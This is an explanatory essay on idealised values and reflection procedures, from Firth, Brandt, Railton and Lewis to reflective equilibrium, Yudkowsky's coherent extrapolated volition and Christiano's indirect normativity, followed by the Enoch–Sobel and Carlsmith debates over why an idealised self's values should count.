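# Idealising and reflecting on values, and whether any procedure can cover every new case

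## What does it mean to refine one's values by reflection?

Refining one's values by reflection means revising what one cares about by learning relevant facts, weighing arguments and comparing one's judgements about different cases. Many philosophers define a person's true or best values as those that an ideal version of this everyday process would produce. The subject belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what claims about value are about and whether any of them are true.

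An ordinary example is Marta, who has kept a close-cut lawn for twenty years and regards her neighbour's unmown meadow as neglect. She is proud of the lawn and likes watching the birds that visit it. One spring she learns that her weedkiller destroys the plants that support the insects the birds eat. She reads more, spends some afternoons in the neighbour's meadow and asks herself why neatness mattered to her. By autumn she has let half the lawn grow. She now wants insects to live there for their own sake, not only as food for birds, and thinks her old opinion of the meadow was wrong.

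Part of the change was clearly an improvement, because Marta wanted birds and stopped using a product that drove them away. The rest is harder to judge. She used to care about neatness and not at all about insects, and now the reverse is nearly true. She knows more than she did, but another neighbour has read the same books and still prefers a lawn. She approves of the change, but she might have approved just as warmly if a good salesman had talked her into plastic turf. Anyone who thinks reflection improves values has to explain how coming to prefer a meadow through reflection differs from being talked into turf by a salesman.

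### Values, attitudes and procedures

Something has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions. Why is it good to help people in need? Because it is good that they get what they need. Why is that good? Perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the person answering can only reply that the thing just is good, and at that point the chain has reached intrinsic value. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining the thing existing entirely by itself and asking whether its existence would still be good. In Marta's view, insects would have failed this test in spring but passed it by autumn.

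The same entry distinguishes what is good from what is good *for* someone. A villain's good health is good for him, though one may deny that it is good. Some theories of reflection concern only what is good for the person who reflects, while others concern everything the person has reason to care about, including other people's lives.

An evaluative attitude is any state of mind in which a person is for or against something, such as a desire, a judgement that it is good, a commitment or an intention. A person's evaluative attitudes can conflict. For example, Marta may judge that the meadow is better left unmown and still want to mow it. A theory of reflection therefore has to specify which attitudes count.

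Idealisation means replacing a person's actual attitudes by those the person would have under improved conditions, such as more knowledge or more time to think. Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last essay of a series on moral anti-realism, tries to make the idea more exact. He starts from the phrase "perfectly wise and informed" and gives it content by describing a reflection procedure through which a person might come to be so. The procedure has two parts:

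- the reflection environment, which consists of the resources available to the person;
- the reflection strategy, which is how the person uses them.

A person's idealised values are the values that the person would hold at the end of a given procedure.

In Gloor's example of an environment for reflection, the person lives somewhere comfortable, perhaps a house by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser that can explain schools of philosophy and gives advice as neutrally as it can. The adviser can set up virtual reality experiments with simulated copies of the person. One copy might read the same philosophers in a different order, while another might live as someone from a poorer family or of a different gender, and each can write up its conclusions. The person can also talk with simulated historical figures, or hand the final decision to a copy whose judgement seems better. At the end,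 whoever has the final say must give the adviser a precise specification of values.

The strategy covers which questions to ask, which experiments to run and when to stop. Gloor places strategies on a scale from conservative to open-minded. People at the conservative end guard some of their opinions against change, and he calls these opinions convictions. People at the open-minded end try to learn as much as possible and favour no view for the time being. An open-minded strategy has to become more conservative near its end because it must eventually produce a result. Gloor considers both extremes unwise for the great majority of people.

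The two parts vary independently. In the house by the lake, Marta could reflect conservatively, treating her concern for living things as settled and asking which garden serves it best. She could also reflect with an open mind, in which case she would ask whether the concern itself rests on a confusion and might spend a simulated life as the neighbour who prefers lawns. Nobody can run a procedure like this, but people can try to work out where it would lead them. Gloor thinks this is worthwhile when the gain in clarity outweighs what they could otherwise have done with the time.

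### Realism and anti-realism

Whether reflection has anything to discover depends on a wider dispute. Realism about value, as Sharon Street (2006) defines it, holds that at least some truths about value are independent of all our evaluative attitudes. Anti-realism denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains the contrast with a diamond. That the diamond consists of carbon does not depend on what anyone thinks, and everyone could be wrong about it. That it is worth $1,000 does depend on people: if all of them thought it worth more, it would be worth more. Realists take moral facts to be like the carbon. Anti-realists fall into three groups:

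- noncognitivists, who hold that moral judgements do not aim at truth at all, so that calling theft wrong is closer to expressing disapproval of it;
- error theorists, who hold that moral judgements aim at truth and always miss, because the world contains nothing that would make them true;
- non-objectivists, who accept moral facts but take them to be like the price.

Anti-realism does not amount to scepticism, since a non-objectivist can allow that people know moral facts, just as they know prices. It also differs from relativism, the view that moral truths vary between people or groups, which a realist could hold too. Philosophers disagree about how to use these labels, and those who call themselves realists do not all mean the same thing by "realism".

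For a realist, reflecting on values resembles other kinds of inquiry. There is something to find, and one method is better than another if it is more likely to find it. Realism does not guarantee that any available method is good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if facts do not depend on our mental activity, all of us can be mistaken about them.

An anti-realist has no such standard readily available, so it is harder for them to explain what makes a change of values an improvement. Suppose Marta's old and new values are two sets of attitudes, and no fact beyond anyone's attitudes favours either. Then it is unclear what she could have been getting closer to. An anti-realist could drop the idea of improvement, but Gloor does not want to, because his own past changes of mind do not seem random to him and he expects more of the same kind. He therefore asks what an anti-realist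 could be uncertain about. One of his answers is the person's own idealised values. Marta can be right or wrong about what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed.

### Evidence of value, or what makes it so

On this answer, reflection makes a person's values what they are, whereas for a realist it gives evidence about values that were already there. The realist's reflection is like a laboratory test of a diamond. The stone was carbon before anyone tested it, and a faulty instrument will give a false reading. Here, reflection is more like the diamond market, where buyers and sellers set the price by what they do.

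A reflection procedure can provide evidence of what is valuable, or it can make things valuable. Idealising subjectivism gives it the second, constitutive role, on which something is valuable relative to a person *because* an idealised version of that person would value it. A realist can agree that perfectly informed people would value what is good, but explain this by saying that they would have noticed that it is good. So even complete agreement among idealised people would not show which side is right.

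Street's own view, which she calls constructivism, is an example of the constitutive role. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) quote her as holding that a normative claim is true if it follows from within the practical point of view, meaning the standpoint of someone who already values things. Her example is Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else and sees no reason to buy a calculator. According to Street, Ann does have a reason to buy one, because it follows from what she values. This kind of view therefore allows people to be wrong about their reasons, but Ann is wrong only about a means. Marta believes that she used to be wrong about what to care about, and a theory can make sense of that belief only if some of her possible attitudes overrule others.

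In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to David Sobel, David Enoch observes that philosophers who build normative facts out of our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. They privilege some, and they need a reason for the selection. A realist has an obvious reason to privilege the responses of calm, well-informed people, who are more likely to notice facts that exist independently of our responses. That reason is not available, at least not in the same form, if our responses make the facts.

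The two roles also differ in what follows if reflection gives conflicting results. Suppose Marta could reflect twice, with equal care, and end up with different values. A realist who believes that one answer is correct can conclude that at least one run went wrong, but still find reflection useful as an imperfect test. On the constitutive view, neither run is mistaken, because there was no correct answer independent of her reflection. Either something makes one run authoritative, or her values are unsettled where the two runs differ.

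### Six demands on a procedure

A reflection procedure fit to settle what a person should value would have to meet several demands at once. The six below are a working list that philosophers have not agreed on as a standard. A *satisfying procedure* is one that meets all six. Later sections test these demands.

1. It gives a determinate answer. A considered verdict that two things are equally good counts as an answer, but the absence of any verdict does not. Gloor says that a person has under-defined values if all the facts about the person fail to pick out one set of values as theirs. This can happen because the person never stops feeling undecided, or because small differences in the set-up lead to confident but very different conclusions. It comes in degrees.

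2. It makes no arbitrary choices where they matter. Every procedure has details that somebody must fix, and they are harmless if the result would be the same either way. Often it might not be. Years of solitary reflection could bring loneliness and boredom, while companions would bring sympathy for their own values. Gloor also takes up a point from the online writer Wei Dai, that ordinary discussion is tied up with competition for status and resources. Reflection without competition might be purer. It might also produce extreme values that nobody could find the motivation to live by.

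3. Its result stays connected to what the person cares about now. If a procedure would turn Marta into someone who cared only about the number of pebbles in her garden, she could fairly ask what that has to do with her. How strong the connection must be is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, on the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases to one another until they agree, reports a disagreement of this kind. Catherine Elgin gives a person's initial commitments a presumption in their favour. Michael DePaul allows for something like a conversion, in which reading Marx or Nietzsche leads a person to abandon them.

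4. It allows the person to be mistaken, even about the procedure. Marta was wrong about the meadow, by her present lights. She could also be wrong about how to reflect, for instance by trusting first impressions and refusing to read anything. If her preferred way of reflecting defined her values, whatever it happened to be, then no preference of that sort could be a mistake.

5. It finishes. A person need not live to see the end, but there must be an end, or there is no result. John Rawls, the political philosopher who gave reflective equilibrium its name, wanted people to consider all the principles that might plausibly fit their judgements, with all the relevant arguments, and doubted that anyone could ever do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the method in this pure form "impossibly demanding", because arguments suggest new versions of a principle and each version attracts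 arguments of its own.

6. It covers the cases the person will meet. Suppose Marta concludes that her garden should be a home for native wildlife. Some years later a butterfly from further south begins to breed there, having moved north by itself as the climate warmed. Is it native? Her conclusion was about native wildlife, and it may contain no answer.

Some of these demands conflict. We could easily get a determinate answer by defining Marta's values as, say, whatever she would think after one hour with one particular book, but the choice of hour and book would be arbitrary. Protecting her present convictions keeps the result close to what she cares about now but gives her less chance to discover that she was mistaken. Checking the procedure itself for mistakes requires more reflection, which delays the result.

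A procedure can be useful even if it falls short. Gloor sees no problem with under-defined values if the person understands and accepts that reflection may end that way. Rawls compared his principles of justice with only a few familiar rivals, and regarded this as a step towards an ideal he had not reached. Such shortfalls are more serious on the constitutive view, because if value consists in the outcome of a procedure, there is no fact about what is valuable for a person wherever the procedure has no outcome.

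How much the sixth demand requires depends on the world the person lives in. A chess player cannot list every position that may come up, but all of them consist of the same pieces on the same board, so the player can represent any of them in advance. A rich world contains more *kinds* of situation than the agent can represent in advance, as if new pieces kept appearing on the board with moves nobody had described. Size alone does not make a world rich in this sense, and the same world may be rich for one agent but not for another that can represent more. Novelty is anything an agent meets that its present information, experience or concepts did not provide for. Marta's butterfly is a small example, because thinking longer about native wildlife would not have prepared her for it unless it had also occurred to her that the line between native and foreign species might move.

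## What procedures have been proposed?

Philosophers wrote the older procedures to define "good" or "right", and did not expect anyone to carry one out in full. Since 2004, some writers on artificial intelligence have described procedures meant to give a very capable machine a goal, so they needed procedures that the machine could run, or whose results it could at least estimate.

Most of these proposals rely on what Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, calls procedural idealisation, which improves how a person thinks without settling beforehand what they should want. Requiring consistent preferences or accurate expectations of what an option would be like is procedural, whereas requiring the person to want whatever is worth wanting is substantive, because it assumes the answer. Sobel adds that a procedural rule can still be arbitrary. For example, a rule that counts only the desires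 Marta has on Tuesdays does not favour lawns over meadows, but it does nothing to reveal what she really cares about.

### An ideal observer

Roderick Firth, an American philosopher, set out in 1952 to explain what people mean when they call an act right. He proposed that they mean that any ideal observer would react to the act in a certain way, roughly by approving of it. Firth took the observer's features from what people already look for in a good judge. The observer:

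- knows all the non-ethical facts;
- can picture all of them vividly at the same time;
- has no personal stake in the matter and no feelings towards particular people or things;
- is consistent;
- is in other respects a normal human being.

The procedure takes an act and all the non-ethical facts as input, and its output is the observer's reaction. The facts must be non-ethical because the definition would be circular if the observer also had to know which acts were right.

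Firth defined ethical statements by an ideal observer's reactions, but he wanted these statements to be true or false in the same way for every speaker. An observer without attachments still needs some dispositions in order to react at all. Firth covers these with the word "normal", but two observers who fit the description might react differently. The observer is also nobody in particular, so Marta's own concerns play no part. Philosophers who wanted to know what is good for a particular person therefore idealised that person instead.

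### Improving a person's own desires

In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed asking which of people's actual desires would survive if they fully considered the relevant facts. The person brings this information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at times when it can make a difference. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, although it needs no therapist. Nobody may praise or scold the person, offer rewards or use loaded language, because only the information should change the person's desires. A desire is rational, in Brandt's sense, if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it.

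Brandt drew on the psychology of conditioning, which holds that people acquire many desires by association and can lose them in a similar way. Suppose Marta dislikes meadows because her father used to rage about a neighbour's weeds. Each time she pictures a meadow and sees clearly that nothing bad follows, the dislike should weaken a little. Brandt counted information as relevant if attending to it would change the desire, and he limited it to what the science and public evidence of the person's own day could supply.

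He wanted to replace vague words such as "good" with something that people could investigate, without relying on moral intuitions, which he suspected merely reflected upbringing. The procedure produces a set of desires, some of which may seem odd or unpleasant to everyone else.

In 1986, Peter Railton proposed a full-information account, on which what is good for a person is what they would want, for themselves as they are, if they knew everything relevant. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, reconstructs it with Railton's own example. Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. An idealised Lonnie, fully rational and fully informed, knows that clear liquids would help and milk would not. He wants the actual Lonnie to desire clear liquids, so on this account they are good for Lonnie.

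The idealised Lonnie advises the actual Lonnie rather than choosing for himself. In simpler versions of the idea, what is good for Lonnie is whatever the idealised Lonnie would want for himself. But someone who knows everything has no use for a map, a language course or a medical diagnosis, so a map would count as worthless to Lonnie even when he was lost. An idealised self may also have acquired refined tastes that the actual self does not share. Railton's adviser keeps his knowledge but considers the actual Lonnie's position, including his ignorance, so he can recommend the map.

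Railton wanted the procedure to support a kind of moral realism in which value is a natural fact. He required that these facts be independent of anyone's opinion of them and that people be able to learn from them by experience. For example, Lonnie might drink clear liquids by chance, feel better, and gradually come to want them when he is ill. Railton also wanted the result to appeal to the person whose good it was, at least if they were rational and aware. In a passage that Sobel quotes, he says that anything else would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

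Lonnie's case is easy because he wants to be well, and the drink is only a means to that. Zhuang considers something good in itself. David is miserable in a foreign country and turns on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival near his flat. Zhuang asks whether a fully informed David would want the actual David to want to go. If the answer depends on the actual David's present love of music, it depends on his state of mind, and Zhuang argues that Railton then loses the independence he wanted. If it depends on a love of music that only the idealised David has, the festival may not benefit the actual David.

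The advice form answers part of this second worry, since an adviser who knows that David would be bored has no evident reason to send him. But it is unclear what the adviser cares about, because Railton starts from the person's actual psychology and leaves open how much new knowledge may change it.

In 1989, the philosopher David Lewis changed both the attitude that counts and the way of improving it. The attitude is valuing, which he took to be a desire to desire. An addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't desires the drug without valuing it. On Lewis's dispositional theory, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. Marta would have to imagine living with the meadow as completely as she can, including the crickets in July and the ticks on the dog, and then notice whether she wants to want it. Reading more about insects would help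 only if it helped her imagine this.

Lewis wanted to explain why values motivate people while still allowing people to be wrong about them. He left open whether "we" covers all of humanity or only the speaker and people like the speaker. If these groups have different dispositions, the choice affects what is valuable.

### Fitting judgements and principles together

Reflective equilibrium begins with moral intuitions, which Brandt distrusted. Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955 as a way of justifying rules of logic. We change a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this is circular but saw no harm in it, because he thought agreement between rules and inferences was the only justification either could have.

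John Rawls applied the method to justice in 1971. It has four steps:

1. Collect considered judgements, meaning confident ones that people make calmly, with adequate information and without a personal stake.
2. Look for principles that would account for them.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, revise one or the other.
4. Continue until they fit.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, the person looks for the principles that best fit the judgements they already hold, and adjusts the judgements that don't quite fit. In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories about, for example, what people are like and how societies work. Wide reflection can change a person much more, because a good argument for a rival view might lead them to give up a prejudice that narrow reflection may only make more consistent.

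Reflective equilibrium produces a set of judgements and principles that support one another, though a new case can upset it. Rawls wanted to use it to justify principles of justice without deriving them from self-evident truths. When a judgement and a principle conflict, the person using the method decides which to revise, and the method does not limit which theories are relevant. Philosophers have since built formal models of the process.

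### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wanted to know what people should have a superintelligent machine do. In answer, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, distinguished a person's decision from their volition. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for A and his volition is for B. Working out a volition means predicting what an improved Fred would choose, and Yudkowsky suggested some rough measures of how shaky the prediction is:

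- spread, when the result is unpredictable or random;
- muddle, when the person's wishes contradict each other, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not;
- distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

He then stated the goal in a single sentence, which he described as poetic. It begins with humankind's wish under four changes:

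- "Knew more" means having the facts right, as with the boxes.
- "Thought faster" means having more time and more brainpower. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes would, after another week's thought, prefer a simpler one.
- "Were more the people we wished we were" covers wishes about one's own character. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
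- "Had grown up farther together" means that the machine should predict how people would influence one another, not what each would become in a padded cell.

The next clauses limit the machine to acting where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". It leaves options open where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made. A strong and settled preference among 10% of people may outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%, so the procedure is not majority voting.

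Yudkowsky made it easier to block an action than to support one, especially when our future selves' reasons would be hard for us to understand. For example, if our remote future selves would very probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, he thought this would probably justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not pressing cheesecake on people now.

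The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" gives people a say in which of their desires count. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky called the procedure an initial dynamic, meaning a starting point for asking what people would want instead. The answer might be a constitution or no machine at all. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should stop safely rather than guess.

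Yudkowsky chose this indirect approach for practical reasons. He thought that programmers who wrote down their favourite moral principles would leave out most of what people care about and make the errors of their own time permanent. He expected later generations to see some ordinary practice of ours the way we see racially segregated buses. He also wanted to give people who disagree about morality less reason to fight over the machine.

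The programmers still have to make many decisions. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard. He was unsure whether someone should review and possibly veto the predicted outcome before the machine acts, since people from 1800 would have vetoed much of the modern world.

In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, Yudkowsky counts the wishes of everyone alive, including young children, but not those of animals or the dead. His reasons are partly political, because living people could object to being excluded. If extrapolated humanity wanted to protect animals or consult the dead, it could still choose to.

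The restatement also covers cases where people disagree. If they disagree only about pizza toppings, the machine should leave toppings alone. If they don't even agree that they would rather not die, the programmers have probably extrapolated them in a silly way and should think again. The programmers' own sense of a plausible result is therefore part of the test.

Combining people's wishes fairly is also difficult. One method starts negotiations from what would happen if a randomly chosen person ruled. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to this method. Suppose 1% of people truly want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The expected value of random rule is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so the other 99% would concede almost anything to avoid it.

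The same extrapolation can also be applied to one person. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an explanatory wiki, presents it as an account of what "right" means. The person considers more arguments, as long as they do not "hack" the brain. This condition excludes the salesman with the plastic turf, but somebody has to decide which arguments count as hacking.

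Kazeev and Phan (2026) also distrust people's raw preferences, but they do not offer a procedure. In *Position*, they propose that AI systems should be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which they present as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. This standard is easier to apply than an extrapolation, though Yudkowsky's complaint about short lists of principles would presumably extend to it.

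### One person in a simulated room

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, wanted a goal that he could state exactly. He took over the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "indirect normativity", which means giving a machine a way of determining its goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano's version needs only one person and runs as follows:

1. Define a mathematical model of a particular human brain. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical essay on the proposal, gives this as the first step.
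2. Specify a simulated environment for the modelled person, with enormous amounts of time and computing power.
3. Let the person reflect there, for instance by studying, writing programs or consulting copies of themselves.
4. Take the person's final output as a utility function, which is a rule that gives every possible world a number for how good it is.

The simulation defines the goal but doesn't have to be run. The machine acts on its best estimate of what the person would have produced. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses this formally. If U(w) is how good someone would judge world w to be after ideal reflection, the machine should choose the action *a* that maximises the expected value E[U(w) | do(*a*)]. Even if U is known, this rule requires a definition of what it means to suppose that the machine does *a*, and philosophers disagree about that.

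Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal to be "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it would not obviously lead to disaster. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The proposal avoids having to combine billions of people's wishes, but only by relying on whoever goes into the room. It also assumes that the right way to guide action is to score outcomes. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* is sympathetic to this assumption but suggests that it may suit the technology better than it suits ethics.

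Lukas Gloor's house by the lake, which he calls "My favorite thinking environment", has a similar layout, though he did not design it to set a machine's goal. Christiano's person also decides how to reflect, but Gloor examines that decision in its own right. A realist can say that the person should stop exploring and form convictions on seeing the correct answer. Gloor thinks realism is probably false, finds no obvious moment to stop, and leaves the timing to the person.

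### A dilemma in three procedures

Marta has saved 20,000 euros. Her brother's plant nursery is failing, and the money would keep it open for another year. The same money could instead buy several thousand mosquito nets for families she will never meet. She believes that she has a special obligation to her brother and that a child's life matters equally wherever the child lives.

In Brandt's procedure, she pictures her brother dismissing his staff, then a child with malaria, and returns to both scenes many times. If she discovers that the nursery would fail a year later anyway, her desire to rescue it may fade. If the rescue would work, neither desire rests on a mistake, so both may survive, and their relative strength will depend on how she divides her attention. She will spend nearly all her time on the children if every person affected gets an equal share, but only half if each option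 does. Brandt asks her to represent the facts vividly and repeatedly, but does not specify how to divide her attention between them.

In reflective equilibrium, Marta starts with her two judgements and looks for principles that fit them. "Always help whoever needs it most" fits her view of children's lives but not her view of what she owes her brother. She could add an exception for family, or dismiss her loyalty as a bias. Narrow reflection may well lead her to add the exception, since that disturbs her views less. If she reflects widely, she will also meet the arguments that loyalty to kin is a product of evolution and that a life without special ties would hardly be worth living. Goodman and Rawls would have her keep whatever she is least willing to give up, but this is little help because she is equally unwilling to give up either judgement.

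Yudkowsky's procedure uses more information. The machine corrects her beliefs about the nursery and predicts what she would think after hearing every argument. It then consults her wishes about her character, and in this case she wants to be both a better sister and a fairer person. Yudkowsky acknowledges that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others, but he does not answer it.

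If the machine extrapolates everyone's values and not only Marta's, people may agree that children should not die of malaria and that nobody should stop sisters from helping their brothers. But they may disagree about how much a sister should be allowed to spend on her brother. The machine would then leave that question alone, as with the pizza toppings, and Marta would still have to decide what to do with her savings.

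### The procedures side by side

| Procedure | What goes in | What happens to it | What comes out | What the author leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | An act and all non-ethical facts | An impartial observer pictures everything at once and reacts | A verdict on the act | Which reactions are "normal" |
| Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy | A person's desires and the available information | The person represents the facts vividly and repeatedly | The desires that survive or appear | How to divide attention between facts |
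| Railton's idealised self | A person's psychology and circumstances | A fully informed version of the person gives advice | What is good for the actual person | How far knowledge may change what the adviser cares about |
| Lewis's dispositional theory | A possible object of value | We imagine it as fully as possible | Whether we desire to desire it | Who "we" are |
| Reflective equilibrium | Considered judgements, principles and, in the wide form, rival views and background theories | The person revises each to fit the others | A set that fits together | Which side gives way, and which theories are relevant |
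| Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition | The minds of all living people | A machine predicts their wishes under improved conditions and looks for agreement | Shared wishes, including wishes about a better procedure | The starting definition, how to weigh wishes, and whether anyone checks the result |
| Christiano's indirect normativity | A model of one person's brain | The modelled person reflects in a simulated environment | A utility function | Which person, and how they should reflect |
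| Gloor's thinking environment | A person with their present opinions | The person reflects with an AI adviser and simulated experiments | A specification of their values | The strategy, and when to form convictions |

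## Why should an idealised self's values count, and who chooses the idealisation?

Every procedure in the table overrules some of what people want. On Railton's account, for example, clear liquids are good for Lonnie even though he wants milk. Few people object when the overruled desire rests on a simple mistake. But the procedures also overrule desires that rest on no obvious mistake, in favour of what an idealised self would want. Why should Marta care what her idealised self would want, when that person does not exist?

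Subjectivists hold that things are good for people because people desire them in the right way. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked them why an idealised self's values should count. Sobel set out this challenge in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) and tried to answer it on their behalf.

### Enoch's watch

Enoch thinks idealising subjectivists can't justify idealisation the way we justify maintaining a watch. We charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism because a well-kept watch is more likely to show the correct time. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, a watch with a flat battery would be right too, and we would lose this reason for charging it. On Enoch's view, idealising subjectivists improve Marta's knowledge and powers of imagination as if this made her values more accurate, while denying that there is any independent fact for those values to match.

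Enoch also considered other reasons that a subjectivist might give for idealising:

- It gives the right answers. If actual desires settled what is good for people, petrol would be good for someone who mistook it for gin. Enoch replied that many different theories could give the right answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour.
- It matches how people justify their opinions. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, as Lewis pointed out. Enoch's explanation was that most people are realists about value without having thought about it, and regard vivid imagination as a good way to detect what is valuable.
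- It is an improvement on ordinary thinking. Perhaps our usual ideas about value are confused, and idealised desires are the best replacement. Enoch allowed that his arguments do not defeat this defence.

This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories in this spirit. He also doubts that they idealised to get the answers they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want, so anyone trying to rig a theory would have chosen a more predictable adviser.

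### A perfect forecast

Sobel's main reply is that the idealisation tracks facts about what an option would be like. These are not facts about value, so a subjectivist can accept them.

He compares the procedure to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The taster rinses their mouth between flavours and is equally hungry for each one. The tester varies the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil the same flavour every time. The tester can do this without knowing which flavour is which or having a view about which should win. These precautions have a clear purpose even if a flavour is the taster's favourite only because they like it best.

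Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture of something is not fully a desire for that thing. Suppose Marta wants plastic turf because she imagines it cool under her feet in July, when it actually gets uncomfortably hot. She wants turf that stays cool, which plastic turf does not. If she still wanted it after spending an afternoon on it, her desire would more plausibly be for plastic turf. Sobel takes this standard from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote of a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

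Enoch argued that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because they adopt subjectivism so that a person's good will not be alien to that person. Sobel disagrees, because desires formed with better information need not feel alien. Visitors who ask local people which restaurants are good do not regard the desires they then form as alien. Some actual desires, such as an addict's craving, do feel alien to the people who have them.

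Enoch was not persuaded and renewed his challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. There is a good case that Sobel's answer is incomplete. Kauppinen observes in *Fittingness and Idealization* that it justifies at best one aspect of idealisation in theories of what is good for a person, and does not extend to moral or aesthetic value. It also does not explain why many of the procedures require the idealised person to be consistent, or to be calm, since an angry man may have a very accurate idea of what revenge would be like.

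Kauppinen has a different answer, which he takes from David Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on uncorrected reactions get into trouble by their own standards. They quarrel, fall ill or choose wallpaper they later find garish. They therefore learn to discount some reactions and rely on others. A point of view is ideal if adopting it is the most reliable way to avoid a given kind of trouble. An impartial spectator's view helps to prevent conflict, an experienced critic's helps to prevent boredom, and a well-informed adviser's protects a person's long-term interests.

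This explanation of why people idealise doesn't assume that they are tracking independent values. It helps less when the ideals conflict. An impartial spectator might tell Marta to spend her 20,000 euros on mosquito nets, while an adviser concerned with her own interests might tell her to keep the money. Kauppinen holds that people are admirable only in particular respects, such as morally or aesthetically. If the same is true of choices, Marta will have an answer from each ideal but no overall answer.

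Some subjectivists would rather do without idealisation. Idealisation often seems necessary because oppressed people may adapt their desires to what they can get, and satisfying those desires does not seem enough for a good life. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that erasing or replacing such desires is a mistake, and that a simpler subjectivism can explain why these people's well-being should not be restricted to fulfilling them. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, counts only people's actual desires for things for their own sake, and uses information to find the means of satisfying them. Enoch thought that even this restriction needs a defence, since it favours some desires over others.

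In the abstract of a talk at the University of Michigan, Dale Dorsey says that both critics and defenders of idealisation overlook the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. He thinks subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If the roles differ, a reason for idealising in one role may not apply in another.

### Correcting mistakes and making values coherent

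In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two things people expect idealisation to do. The first is to correct instrumental mistakes, which are mistakes about how to achieve one's aims. In his example, Alfred takes his dog Doggo to the park to make Doggo happy, unaware that Doggo is a simple robot that feels nothing. Alfred's aim is clear, and better information would show him that the trips don't serve it.

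Idealisation also has to make conflicting values coherent. Suppose a man wants his co-worker to suffer and also wishes he did not want this. He may have no false beliefs about the co-worker, suffering or himself. A procedure that removes his malice and keeps his wish to be rid of it favours one of his attitudes over the other, and information alone does not determine that choice.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose designers have written the goal "maximise paperclips" into a particular part of its program. Anyone could read the goal there, and could check that it stayed the same while making Clippy cleverer. If human values were stored in this way, we could find out what people ultimately wanted without idealising them. Carlsmith assumes that human values are instead a tangle of desires, habits and opinions. If so, the procedure cannot be instructed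 to leave a person's values unchanged, because there is no complete set of values to protect until it has finished. He admits that others may dispute this assumption.

He suspects that idealising subjectivism appeals to people partly because they confuse the two jobs. In the examples of Lonnie's milk, Fred's diamond and the glass of petrol, a person has a clear aim and a false belief. Sobel's forecast goes somewhat further, since experience of plastic turf might change whether Marta wants it for its own sake. But Marta could have perfect forecasts of her brother's closed nursery and of a child with malaria, and still be torn between them.

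### Insight or manipulation?

To see how much authority an idealised self should have, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information. No human brain could hold that much, so he gives this idealised self a brain the size of a galaxy. The idealised self shows him its ideal world, in which complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something that Carlsmith has no concept for. The idealised self says it is a little like happiness, and mentions abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether what the machines are computing is conscious, the idealised self says the closest short answer is no.

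Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, which he already understands and likes. The successor tells him this would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

On the constitutive view, the successor is right only if the proper procedure produced it, however intelligent it is. Carlsmith cannot tell whether it did by looking at the machines, because he does not understand what they are for. He knows that he would agree with the successor if he went through the same process, but he would also agree if that process had ruined his judgement. A realist could at least ask whether minds of this kind are good at detecting value, whereas a subjectivist can test the successor's reliability only on questions of fact.

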